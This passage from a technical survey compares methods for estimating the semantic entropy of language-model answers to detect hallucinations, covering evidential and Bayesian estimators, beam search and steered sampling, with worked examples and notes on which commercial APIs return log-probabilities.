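They also tried computing the leftover from length-normalised probabilities with no end token. This version performed worst at every sample size and deteriorated sharply as answers were added. In the St Peter's Basilica example, the normalised weights would be 0.80 for "vatican" and √0.32 = 0.57 for "vatican city", so the leftover would be 1 − 0.80 − 0.57 = −0.37. Each further distinct wording lowers the result, so a question with many different answers can receive the lowest uncertainty.

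Even when computed correctly, the leftover probability does not measure disagreement among the sampled answers, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives two contradictory answers with probability 0.5 each and both are sampled, the leftover probability is 0, although the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats.

### Evidential Semantic Entropy

*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) combines the unsampled probability with the split between clusters. Its example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The five sampled answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii".

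The paper describes two scenarios. In the first, the five sampled answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for answers that were not sampled. In the second, each probability is half as large, which leaves 0.6. The five answers form four clusters, and rescaling gives these clusters shares of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 in both scenarios. The 2024 formula therefore gives the same entropy for both, 1.55 bits (1.07 nats). The paper prints 2 bits, but that would be the entropy of four equally likely clusters.

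Evidential Semantic Entropy starts from the unrescaled probabilities. It merges answers that entail each other, as usual, but also records entailments that hold in only one direction. For example, "queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth", but not the reverse, because "queen elizabeth" could refer to another queen.

The method then lists mutually exclusive candidate meanings, which here are George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anything else. It assigns each cluster's probability to the set of candidates consistent with the cluster's answer. "George vi" is consistent with one candidate and "queen elizabeth" with two. The leftover probability goes to the set of all five, because an unsampled answer could have any meaning. The rules for assigning probability to sets come from evidence theory, an extension of probability theory.

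To get back to ordinary probabilities, the method divides each set's probability equally among its members. In the first scenario, George VI gets the 0.5 assigned to him alone plus a fifth of the leftover, 0.04, for a total of 0.54. Elizabeth II gets 0.1 from the specific answer, half of the 0.1 from the vague one and 0.04 from the leftover, for a total of 0.19. The method then applies the entropy formula to the five resulting probabilities.

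| Candidate meaning | Leftover 0.2 | Leftover 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| Anything else | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.27 | 1.52 |

In the ten-answer example, the four meanings and "anything else" would each receive 0.076 of the 0.38. The estimate is 1.33 nats, compared with 0.84 from the 2024 formula, 1.09 from counting and 1.42 from Chao–Shen.

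The equal division is a convention, and the sample provides no evidence for it. "Anything else" counts as one candidate however many meanings it covers, so unseen meanings receive a probability of 0.076 in the example, well below the Good–Turing estimate of 0.2. With k clusters and no one-way entailments, there are k + 1 candidates, so the entropy estimate cannot exceed log(k + 1).

The method can also give a positive estimate for a unanimous sample. For the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it returns 0.20 nats if only the common meaning has appeared and the exact value of 0.325 if both have appeared. With ten answers, its mean squared error is 0.006, compared with 0.037 for the 2024 formula with each wording counted once and 0.049 for counting. This is the ideal case, because all the leftover probability belongs to unseen meanings.

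In two of the paper's TriviaQA examples, Falcon wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of the fictional Sergeant Cuff and correctly gave albedo as the astronomical term for reflective ability. The 2024 formula gave 0 for both. The new score was higher for the wrong answer (0.47 bits, with a leftover of 0.202) than for the correct one (0.28 bits, with a leftover of 0.099). Semantic entropy itself might not separate these cases, since a large leftover can also come from different wordings of one answer.

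### Results in 40 experiments

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on four sets of 500 questions, with five short answers per question. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the ten models.

| Questions | Counting | 2024 formula | Leftover alone | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
| SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.761 |
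| SVAMP | 0.798 | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| All 40 combinations | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.793 |

The evidential score beat the 2024 formula in 37 of the 40 combinations, tied in one and lost in two. The average gain was 0.018, smaller than the typical interval of ±0.02 to ±0.04 around a single result. The consistency of the gain is better evidence than its size. However, the 40 results are not independent, because the models answered the same four sets of questions and several of the models belong to the same family.

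It is less clear that the leftover produced the gain. The evidential method also clusters differently, uses one-way entailment and includes the end token, and no experiment isolates the effects of these changes. The comparison of variants covered only the final entropy formula. The study also did not measure how close the estimates came to the model's semantic entropy.

The sampling settings may also inflate the leftover. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues truncated sampling in the same way as Farquhar and colleagues, but their formula uses the model's original token probabilities. If their code also uses these probabilities, a three-token answer could have a leftover of 0.27 even when the truncated sampler could produce no other answer.

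### Long answers

When answers are long, a few samples leave almost all the probability unsampled. *LLM Probability Concentration* describes generation as movement through a branching tree. If a model has B plausible choices per token on average, an answer of N tokens has about Bᴺ plausible versions. Suppose B is 1.5 and all versions are equally likely. Ten samples could cover all of the roughly 8 versions of a five-token answer, but at most 17% of the 58 or so versions at ten tokens and 0.3% of the roughly 3,300 at twenty.

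A leftover of 0.997 barely limits the missing mass. It also makes the evidential estimate nearly log(k + 1), which depends only on the number of clusters, k. If ten long answers all have the same meaning, the estimate is close to log 2 = 0.69 nats even when the true semantic entropy is 0. Short answers can have the same problem. One TriviaQA question, about the mountain whose peak is farthest from the Earth's centre, had a leftover of 0.998 and a score of 2.58 bits, the maximum for six candidates.

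Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore limit their claims to short answers. Length normalisation is no remedy, because its weights are not probabilities.

### Beam search

The unsampled probability shrinks faster if each new answer has a new wording, but random sampling often repeats answers. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with ten samples per TriviaQA question from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 30–50% of very short answers were repeats, compared with about 17% of answers of eight or more tokens.

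They propose beam search instead. At each step the software extends the M partial answers it has kept, compares the extensions and keeps the M most likely. It ends with M distinct, highly probable answers, called beams. The search involves no random draws, so repeating it gives the same estimate. The estimate's error is therefore all bias, caused by leaving out the answers outside the beams.

Fadeeva and colleagues derive a condition under which beams are more accurate than random samples. They consider a dissimilarity score, which is the average difference in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the answer given to the user and other answers from the model. Random sampling estimates this average without bias. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the estimate from M samples has a variance of at most 1/(4M) and a typical error of at most 1/(2√M).

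Let m be the total probability of the beams. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives the average dissimilarity inside the beams. This differs from the true average by 1 − m times the gap between the averages inside and outside, and the gap is at most 1. From these limits they conclude that beams have the smaller error if

m > 1 − 1/(2√M),

which is 0.842 for ten beams. Strictly, the condition compares the largest possible error of each method. If the dissimilarity varies little, random sampling has a smaller error than this limit, and the comparison then depends on the actual variance and gap.

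The beams' total probability exceeded 0.842 on 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. That share was 40.9% for the shortest answers and 2.2% for answers of about six tokens. In five worked examples, the total probability of ten beams was between 0.40 and 0.86.

The condition does not apply to entropy, because a small probability outside the beams can change entropy without limit, while it can change an average of values between 0 and 1 only slightly. Suppose the beams hold 0.842 of the probability and all have the same meaning, and the remaining 0.158 is spread evenly over a thousand other meanings. The rescaled beams give an entropy of 0, but the true value is 1.53 nats.

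Different wordings can also have the same meaning. For a question about the currency of Cyprus, five of the ten beams were "Euro", "euro", "Euros", "EURO" and "euros". These five improve the estimate of that meaning's probability, but they leave fewer beams for finding other meanings.

An appendix reports a test of semantic entropy with beams on six question sets, scored by the prediction–rejection ratio. This ratio is 0 if dropping the most uncertain answers works no better than dropping answers at random, and 1 if it works perfectly. The average rose from 0.401 with random samples to 0.472 with beams, and the ratio rose on every set. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the beams, because the formula changed too. The sampled version averages −log p̂(c) with equal weight for every cluster, the same fault as in the 2023 formula, while the beam version uses the ordinary entropy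 formula.

Like the 2024 formula, this beam estimate discards the leftover probability. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a hybrid that keeps it. They take some answers from beam search, draw the rest at random while excluding the beams, and divide the leftover probability equally among the random answers. Suppose the five wordings in the ten-answer example were beams, and five further draws gave meaning A three times, B once and a new meaning once. Each draw would get a weight of 0.38/5 = 0.076, and the entropy would be 0.99 nats.

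For semantic entropy, the hybrid is clearly better than dividing the unsampled probability equally among candidate meanings, because the extra draws show which meanings the unsampled wordings have. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the hybrid only on dissimilarity and related scores, using 500 questions from each of two sets. It sometimes did best, but the gains were inconsistent and depended on the number of beams.

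Beam search loses its advantage as answers get longer. For the dissimilarity score, the gain became negligible at about seven tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains why high-probability sequences can be unrepresentative with the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most likely single sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for more than 53% of the probability. The ten most likely sequences account for 0.4%, and none of them has more than one tail.

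*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) describes a method between beam search and random sampling. It adds random noise to the log-probabilities so that the sequences it draws are an exact sample without replacement. The number of model evaluations grows linearly with the number of sequences and their maximum length. On a translation task, Kool et al. used the sequences to build low-variance estimators of the model's entropy. That entropy is over wordings, so the result does not show how well the method would estimate semantic entropy.

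### Steering towards new meanings

Other methods search for new meanings directly. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that ordinary sampling finds different meanings only by chance. Its method, SDLG, takes a finished answer and replaces a word that matters to its meaning. The model then generates the rest of the answer from that point.

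Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead change the token probabilities while the model writes. Before each token, an entailment classifier compares the possible continuations with all earlier answers. The sampler then subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of each continuation:

log q̃(token) = log p(token) − λE.

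Here p is the model's probability, E is the similarity to the closest earlier answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Softmax turns the results into probabilities. Since the classifier has to classify unfinished sentences, Park and Cho trained it on truncated examples, updating only about 0.3% of its parameters.

Steering makes rare meanings appear too often. To correct for this, each answer s gets an importance weight,

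w(s) = p(s)/q(s),

where p(s) is its sequence probability under the model and q(s) its probability under the steered sampler. The share of a cluster is the sum of its weights divided by the sum of all weights.

Suppose two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and steering draws each half the time. Answers with the first meaning get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and answers with the second get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If ten draws give five answers with each meaning, the weights add up to 9 and 1, which gives the correct shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Steering lowers the chance of missing the rarer meaning in ten draws from 35% to 0.1%, and the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 0.049 to 0.017.

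Too much steering makes the estimate worse. If the sampler draws the common meaning only 10% of the time, it will miss that meaning entirely in 35% of samples, and weighting cannot recover an answer that was not drawn. When the common meaning does appear, its weight is 9, compared with 0.11 for the rare one, so a single answer can dominate the estimate.

The effective sample size measures this loss. It is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of answers when all weights are equal and falls as they become less equal. In the example with five answers of each meaning, it is 6.1 out of 10. Park and Cho report that it stayed above 40% of their sample size of 16, or more than 6.4 equally weighted answers.

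They also add a control variate, a correction that reduces variance by subtracting a related quantity whose average is known. As printed, the correction has no effect because it subtracts a multiple of the weighted average of deviations from the mean under the same weights, which is always 0.

With 16 answers per question, steering had a higher AUROC than ordinary sampling in all 15 combinations of model and question set that Park and Cho report, and the average rose from 0.74 to 0.82. On the 11 combinations that also include SDLG, steering averaged 0.81 and SDLG 0.78, although Park and Cho used their own simplified version of SDLG. Each result comes from subsamples of 200 questions, with standard deviations mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, so the difference between steering and SDLG is uncertain.

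In Park and Cho's results, the average gain over ordinary sampling was 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on both CoQA and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. This comparison does not support their claim that the advantage is clearer on open or ambiguous questions than on TriviaQA.

Steering also produced more clusters, but some were not meaningful. When Park and Cho asked a Llama model for a way to measure the Hubble constant, eight ordinary answers covered two methods, while eight steered answers fell into seven clusters. One of the seven contained a new method, the cosmic microwave background, and four contained nonsensical or unfinished text. Importance weights should reduce the influence of answers that steering made much more likely, but each of those answers still takes up one of the samples. The study did not compare the entropy estimates with a reference value, so the higher AUROC does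 not show that the estimates were more accurate.

The method is also slow. Each answer depends on the earlier ones, so the model cannot generate them in parallel. If the sampler checks 20 possible tokens at each step, the tenth answer requires 180 comparisons per token, each in both directions.

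## Bayesian estimators

A Bayesian estimator returns a distribution over possible entropies, whereas the earlier estimators return a single number. It starts with a prior distribution over the probabilities the model might give to each meaning, then updates it using the sampled answers. Since every set of probabilities has an entropy, the updated distribution determines a distribution over the entropy. The mean of this entropy distribution is the estimate, and its variance shows how uncertain the estimate is.

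### The Dirichlet estimate

Suppose for now that we know the number of possible meanings, K. The usual starting belief is a Dirichlet prior, which has one adjustable number, α. With α = 1, all sets of K probabilities that add up to one are equally plausible. A smaller α favours sets in which a few meanings have most of the probability, and a larger α favours sets in which the probabilities are nearly equal.

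Updating this belief only takes addition. A cluster with n(c) answers gets the parameter n(c) + α, as if we had already seen α imaginary answers with each meaning. The mean entropy then has a closed form, which goes back to work by Wolpert and Wolf in the mid-1990s:

E[H] = ψ(n + Kα + 1) − Σ [(n(c) + α)/(n + Kα)] ψ(n(c) + α + 1).

The sum runs over all K meanings, with n(c) = 0 for those that did not appear. Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments. For a whole number m, ψ(m + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m minus a constant, and the constants cancel in this formula. Ciosek and colleagues derive a similar but longer formula for the variance.

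In the ten-answer example, the clusters hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers. With α = 1 and four possible meanings, the parameters are 7, 3, 2 and 2, and the formula gives 3.25 − 2.12 = 1.13 nats. James–Stein shrinkage instead computes the entropy of one set of averaged shares, which would be 1.23 nats with the same parameters. This is higher because entropy is concave.

The next table changes only the assumptions and keeps the same ten answers.

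| Possible meanings | Estimate with α = 0.5 | Estimate with α = 1 | Standard deviation of the belief with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 3.78 | 4.14 | 0.06 |

Increasing K, the assumed number of possible meanings, from four to ten raises the estimate by 0.69 nats, more than four times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is therefore misleading on its own, because it is calculated as if K were correct. With K = 100, the posterior is narrower than with K = 4, although the evidence is the same.

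A good guess at K can make the estimate much more accurate. For the model with two meanings of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats. With K = 2 and α = 1, ten unanimous answers give an estimate of 0.25 nats, while counting gives 0. The mean squared error over all samples of ten is 0.018, compared with 0.049 for counting. But if we assume K = 10, a unanimous sample gives 1.49 nats, and every other sample gives more.

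### Why a fixed prior nearly fixes the answer

Setting α = 1 strongly favours high entropy, even though it treats all sets of probabilities alike. Most sets of a hundred probabilities have no dominant member, so nearly all of them have high entropy. The table shows what three priors imply about entropy for a hundred possible meanings.

| α | Mean entropy before sampling | Standard deviation before sampling | Estimate after ten unanimous answers |
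|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.78 | 0.22 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 4.19 | 0.05 | 4.08 |

With α = 1, ten answers that all agree lower the estimate by only 0.11 nats. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) notes that such priors produce wrong estimates with low variance, even for large samples. A narrow range then reflects the prior more than the data.

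Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, who returned to the problem in *Entropy and inference, revisited*, proposed mixing Dirichlet priors with different values of α. Since each α almost determines the entropy, they chose the mixing weights to spread the belief about entropy nearly evenly between 0 and log K:

weight(α) ∝ Kψ₁(Kα + 1) − ψ₁(α + 1),

where ψ₁ is the derivative of ψ. The right-hand side is the rate at which the expected entropy rises with α. Where a small change in α moves the entropy a long way, that stretch of α gets more weight. The data then shift the weights towards the values of α that predicted them best.

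With a hundred possible meanings and ten unanimous answers, this mixture gives an estimate of about 0.1 nats instead of 4.08. For the ten-answer example, it gives about 1.4 nats with ten possible meanings and between 1.5 and 1.6 with a hundred, whereas the fixed prior with α = 1 gave 1.82 and 4.14. The estimate still depends on the number of possible meanings, but much less than it did under the fixed prior.

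The mixture requires a value for K. Archer, Park and Pillow, in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013), avoided this by using the Pitman–Yor process, a prior that allows infinitely many categories and a long tail of rare ones. They also mixed over its parameters to make the prior over entropy roughly flat.

### A belief about the number of meanings

Ciosek and colleagues designed a Bayesian estimator specifically for semantic entropy. They fixed α at 0.5 and treated K as unknown, learning a belief about it from data, rather than using a prior with infinitely many categories.

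To learn it, they generated a hundred answers to each of 200 training questions and counted the distinct meanings. If 30% of the training questions had two meanings, K = 2 gets a starting probability of 0.3. For a new question, the method discards every K smaller than the number of meanings already seen and rescales the remaining probabilities. It then computes the mean and variance of the entropy for each possible K and combines them:

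E[H] = average over K of E[H | K],

Var[H] = average over K of Var[H | K] + variance over K of E[H | K].

Suppose that, in the ten-answer example, the training questions leave a probability of 0.5 for four meanings, 0.3 for five and 0.2 for ten. With α = 1, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 1.13 + 0.3 × 1.27 + 0.2 × 1.82 = 1.31 nats. The standard deviation is 0.30, twice what it was with K fixed at four, because it now includes how much the estimate varies with K.

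Spreading the belief over several values of K also helps with the problem that Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek addressed. A fixed α implies a different entropy for each K, so uncertainty about K widens the belief about entropy.

But when the method updates the belief about K, it uses the sample only to rule out values that are too small, and it leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. Suppose K = 1 and K = 2 are equally likely at first, and ten answers all have the same meaning. This agreement is certain if K = 1 and has probability 2/11 if K = 2 and α = 1. Bayes' rule would therefore raise the probability that K = 1 from 0.5 to 0.85, but this method leaves it at 0.5.

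### Sequence probabilities as lower limits

A meaning's probability is at least the summed probability of its sampled wordings. In the ten-answer example, these lower limits are 0.45 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C, 0.02 for D and 0 for an unseen meaning. Since B, C and D have a combined probability of at least 0.17, A's probability cannot exceed 0.83.

Ciosek and colleagues remove every set of probabilities that violates a limit and rescale the belief over the rest. For a Dirichlet belief over four meanings with α = 1, the limits reduce the chance that A is below 0.45 from 36% to zero.

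Using sequence probabilities this way avoids the distortion in the likelihood-weighted estimator. If only a few of a meaning's many wordings were sampled, its lower limit is small, but its probability can still be high. The counts and the prior determine how the remaining 0.38 of the probability is divided among all the meanings.

The mean entropy under the restricted belief has no closed formula, so the method integrates numerically. It draws random sets of probabilities that satisfy the limits. In the example, it splits the spare 0.38 at random and adds the pieces to the four limits. One draw might be 0.55, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.12, which has an entropy of 1.18 nats. The estimate is the average entropy of the draws, with each draw weighted in proportion to its density under the Dirichlet belief.

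Estimating the entropy takes much less computation than generating the answers. Ciosek and colleagues report that generation took more than a week on one A100 GPU, while estimating all the entropies took about 12 minutes on a CPU.

The limits are valid only if the sequence probabilities are correct. For example, if the software omitted end tokens, the limits could add up to more than one, and no set of probabilities would satisfy them. For long answers, the limits are close to 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the counts and the prior.

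Sequence probabilities also make the estimate informative when there is only one answer. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate from a single answer is 0.50 nats if we ignore the answer's probability. If we use that probability and it is 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.19 nats, because the other meaning can have a probability of at most 0.1.

### When to stop sampling

The method computes the variance of the entropy after every answer, so it can also adjust how many answers it samples. It stops sampling once the variance is at or below a chosen threshold γ. A higher γ means fewer answers but a less certain estimate.

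The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed. Both the formula and the pseudocode continue sampling until the variance exceeds γ, which would stop sampling while the estimate is still uncertain. The paper's explanation that a larger γ allows fewer samples is correct only if sampling continues until the variance falls below γ.

The variance measures how uncertain the entropy is, which differs slightly from how hard the question is, although Ciosek and colleagues describe the rule as giving more samples to harder questions. With two possible meanings, α = 1 and counts alone, ten unanimous answers leave a variance of 0.026, while a 5–5 split leaves only 0.003. The unanimous sample leaves more uncertainty because entropy changes quickly when one probability is near zero and hardly at all when the two are nearly equal.

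If it used only counts, the rule would often sample more answers for questions where the model is consistent. With sequence probabilities, a single answer with a probability of 0.9 reduces the variance to 0.008, so sampling can stop early on short, highly probable answers.

### Results for hallucination detection

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on the same twelve combinations of model and question set as in their comparison of weighting with counting. For each combination, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions at temperature 1. They used the first 200 questions to train the belief about K and the other 800 to test the estimator. They drew smaller samples from the stored answers with replacement, so the same answer could appear more than once in a sample.

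A separate answer, generated at temperature 0.1, was judged right or wrong. It counted as wrong if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was too low.

The table compares the AUROC of the Bayesian estimator with that of counting when every question gets the same number of answers.

| Answers | Llama-2 on Natural Questions: counting | Llama-2 on Natural Questions: Bayesian | Average of twelve: counting | Average of twelve: Bayesian |
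|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.669 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian estimator had a higher AUROC than counting in all twelve combinations with both two and five answers, but its average lead shrank from 0.071 with two answers to 0.016 with five. With six or more answers, counting was slightly ahead for Mistral on TriviaQA (0.698 against 0.691 with six).

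The method performs even better when the number of answers can vary between questions, with the average number kept the same. According to the published version's abstract, it needs 53% of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues' method needs to reach the same AUROC. The figure was 59% in an earlier draft, which is also the source of the AUROCs quoted here.

The Bayesian estimator sometimes did worse than P(True), a method that prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true" as a score. For Mistral on Natural Questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.635 for the Bayesian estimator with one answer and 0.705 with two. On SQuAD, P(True) had 0.687, compared with 0.628 for the Bayesian estimator with one answer and 0.667 with two. The Bayesian estimator needed about three answers per question to outperform P(True) on this model.

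For Mistral on SQuAD, the log-probability of one low-temperature answer did even better, at 0.698. With five answers, the Bayesian estimator outperformed both methods in all twelve combinations.

The performance of P(True) depended heavily on the model. With Llama-2, its AUROC was between 0.436 and 0.469 on all four question sets, which is worse than guessing. Mistral is the largest of the three models and the only one for which P(True) beat the Bayesian estimator, but three models are too few to show that size was the reason.

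### How much comes from the prior

Ciosek and colleagues did not test the prior and the sequence probabilities separately. They say the lower limits are key to good results, and the arithmetic of small samples supports this claim.

With one answer per question, the counts and the belief about K are the same for every question. Only the sequence probability differs, so it accounts for all of the AUROC above 0.5. With two answers per question, the answers either agree or disagree, so a Bayesian estimate from counts alone would take only two values, the higher one for disagreement. Its AUROC would equal that of counting.

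A Dirichlet estimate also ranks the seven possible splits of five answers in the same order as counting does. Learning K from training questions doesn't change this order, because a sample with more clusters only rules out more small values of K. So for samples of up to five answers, the prior alone cannot improve the AUROC. The gain has to come from the sequence probabilities, although the prior affects how they change the scores.

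For example, suppose there are two possible meanings and α = 1. If two sampled answers have the same meaning but both have very improbable wordings, the estimate is 0.46 nats. If they have different meanings and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the estimate must be between 0.20 and 0.33 nats. Counting would assign higher entropy to the pair that disagrees. The Bayesian ranking is better if the improbable wordings reflect uncertainty about the answer, and worse if they only reflect the many ways of saying the same thing.

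The prior matters much more for the entropy estimate than for AUROC. Ciosek and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for Llama-2 on TriviaQA and found that AUROC barely changed, but this does not show that the entropy estimates were stable. In the ten-answer example with ten possible meanings, raising α from 0.5 to 1 increases the count-only estimate by 0.25 nats.

The papers on Bayesian estimators also claim much better estimates of semantic entropy, but their comparisons measure how well the estimates detect hallucinations. None reports the error against a reference entropy.

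### When the training questions differ from those in use

The 200 training questions came from the same set as the 800 test questions, and the experiments used a separate belief about K for each model and question set. Ciosek and colleagues did not test how well a belief learned on one kind of question works on another, which matters because a deployed system may receive trivia, arithmetic and open-ended requests in any order.

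The entropy estimates could be badly off. Suppose answers to the training questions usually had ten meanings, and the model then gives ten unanimous answers to a factual question. With K = 10 and α = 0.5, the estimate from the counts is 1.05 nats. Sequence probabilities can limit the error when answers are short, but not when they are long. For example, if a short answer has one wording with a probability of 0.9, the other nine meanings share at most 0.1, so the estimate cannot exceed 0.54 nats.

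The opposite mismatch makes estimates too low. A prior trained on questions whose answers have only one or two meanings gives little probability to the many meanings not yet seen among the answers to an open-ended question. The method also caps the number of meanings at the largest number found in training, which can itself be too low because a hundred answers to a training question can miss rare meanings.

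A wrong belief about K may barely affect the AUROC within one question set, because it tends to raise or lower all the scores together. But it does affect a system that declines to answer when the estimated entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. It can also affect the stopping rule, because the variance depends on the belief about K.

The 53% figure excludes the answers needed for training. Training on 200 questions with 100 answers each takes 20,000 answers for every model and kind of question. If the method then needs 5.3 answers per question where counting needs ten, it must be used on about 4,300 questions to save as many answers as training used. Training on fewer answers would reduce that number of questions but give a rougher belief.

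### Setting the prior from the question itself

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use no training questions. They keep the Dirichlet belief, the lower limits and the variance threshold, and they print the threshold's direction correctly. They use a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, as their belief about K and set its mean separately for each question.

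That mean comes from the perplexity of the first answer, which is one divided by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Sun and colleagues give more weight to tokens whose deletion changes the meaning of the sentence more.

Perplexity is a rough guide to the number of meanings, K. If an answer has three important tokens with two equally likely choices each, there are eight possible combinations, but a perplexity based on those tokens is only 2. The method also excludes any K above three times this perplexity, unless the sample already contains more meanings than that. With a perplexity of 1.25 and four observed meanings, it excludes a fifth.

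Unlike Ciosek and colleagues, they use the counts to update the relative probabilities of different values of K. As printed, however, their formula uses the same evidence twice, because it averages the likelihood of the counts over a belief that already includes those counts. Bayes' rule requires the belief from before the update.

They also changed the sampling. Like SDLG, their method creates new answers by replacing an important token, here with one of its three most likely alternatives. Each new answer raises its cluster's count by the probability of the substituted token (0.05, for example) instead of by 1. A further rescaling makes the total of the Dirichlet parameters grow by one per answer.

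Sun and colleagues tested their method with three models on four question sets, choosing thresholds so that it used the same average number of answers as the other methods. With an average of two answers per question, its average AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.710 for SDLG and 0.700 for ordinary semantic entropy. With five, the three averages were 0.861, 0.810 and 0.800. The abstract reports an average improvement of 12.6% at two answers, which is a relative gain; the absolute difference from SDLG was 0.089.

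The labels may favour methods that measure variation between answers. Sun and colleagues generated three answers to each question and labelled the question a hallucination if any answer contradicted the reference. A question with two right answers and one wrong one therefore counts as a hallucination, and its answers also vary. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-2 hallucinated on 98.5% of questions, so its AUROC of 0.959 depends on the few questions where it did not.

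They removed parts of their method one at a time for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC.

| Version | Average of two answers | Average of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic entropy, fixed number of answers | 0.759 | 0.866 |
| Bayesian estimate, fixed number of answers | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Full method, but with K fixed at one more than observed | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Full method, but with ordinary sampling | 0.823 | 0.892 |
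| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |

With two answers, the Bayesian estimate raised the AUROC by 0.039, and varying the number of answers raised it by a further 0.057. In this test, allocating samples across questions helped more than the estimator did. Replacing the question-specific prior with a fixed K lowered the AUROC by 0.043, but the question-specific prior comes from token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of a prior from the value of those probabilities either. Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with that of Ciosek and colleagues.

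## Estimating when an API returns no token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token. Most people use the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), and McCabe and colleagues note that commercial providers do not always return log-probabilities. Without them, an estimate of semantic entropy has to come from the text of the answers.

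### What OpenAI and Anthropic return

OpenAI has two main interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, as of November 26, 2026, Chat Completions could return the log-probability of each token in an answer and of up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. Users could also set the temperature from 0 to 2.

These options don't work when a model reasons before it answers. As of November 25, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, truncation settings and log-probabilities from every request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. On November 22, OpenAI listed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting it, so they presumably return no log-probabilities either.

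Requesting several answers at once has also become harder. On October 4, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allowed between 1 and 128 answers per request. By November 26, newer models rejected any request that specified the number of answers, even 1. The Responses interface has no option for requesting several answers, and as of November 22 OpenAI advised sending a separate request for each one.

Even when log-probabilities are available, they may not give the full sequence probability. OpenAI offers them for the tokens in the message's content, which does not include the end token. That token can matter a lot for short answers, as in the St Peter's Basilica example. It matters less for multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, where a single request with reasoning switched off can return the probabilities of all the letters without any sampling.

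Anthropic offers an interface to its Claude models that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability option as "ignored", so a request that sets it succeeds but returns no probabilities. Each request returns exactly one answer. On Claude 4.7 and later models, a temperature below 1 causes an error, and the interface lowers any temperature above 1 to 1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, can also reject temperature and truncation settings.

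| Models | Documentation date (2026) | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Several answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | November 25–26 | No | Fixed by OpenAI | Not on newer models |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning on | November 25–26 | No | Fixed by OpenAI | Not on newer models |
| The same three, reasoning off | November 25–26 | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives per token | 0 to 2 | Not on newer models |
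| Claude 4.7 and later, OpenAI-compatible interface | Autumn | No | 1 only | No |

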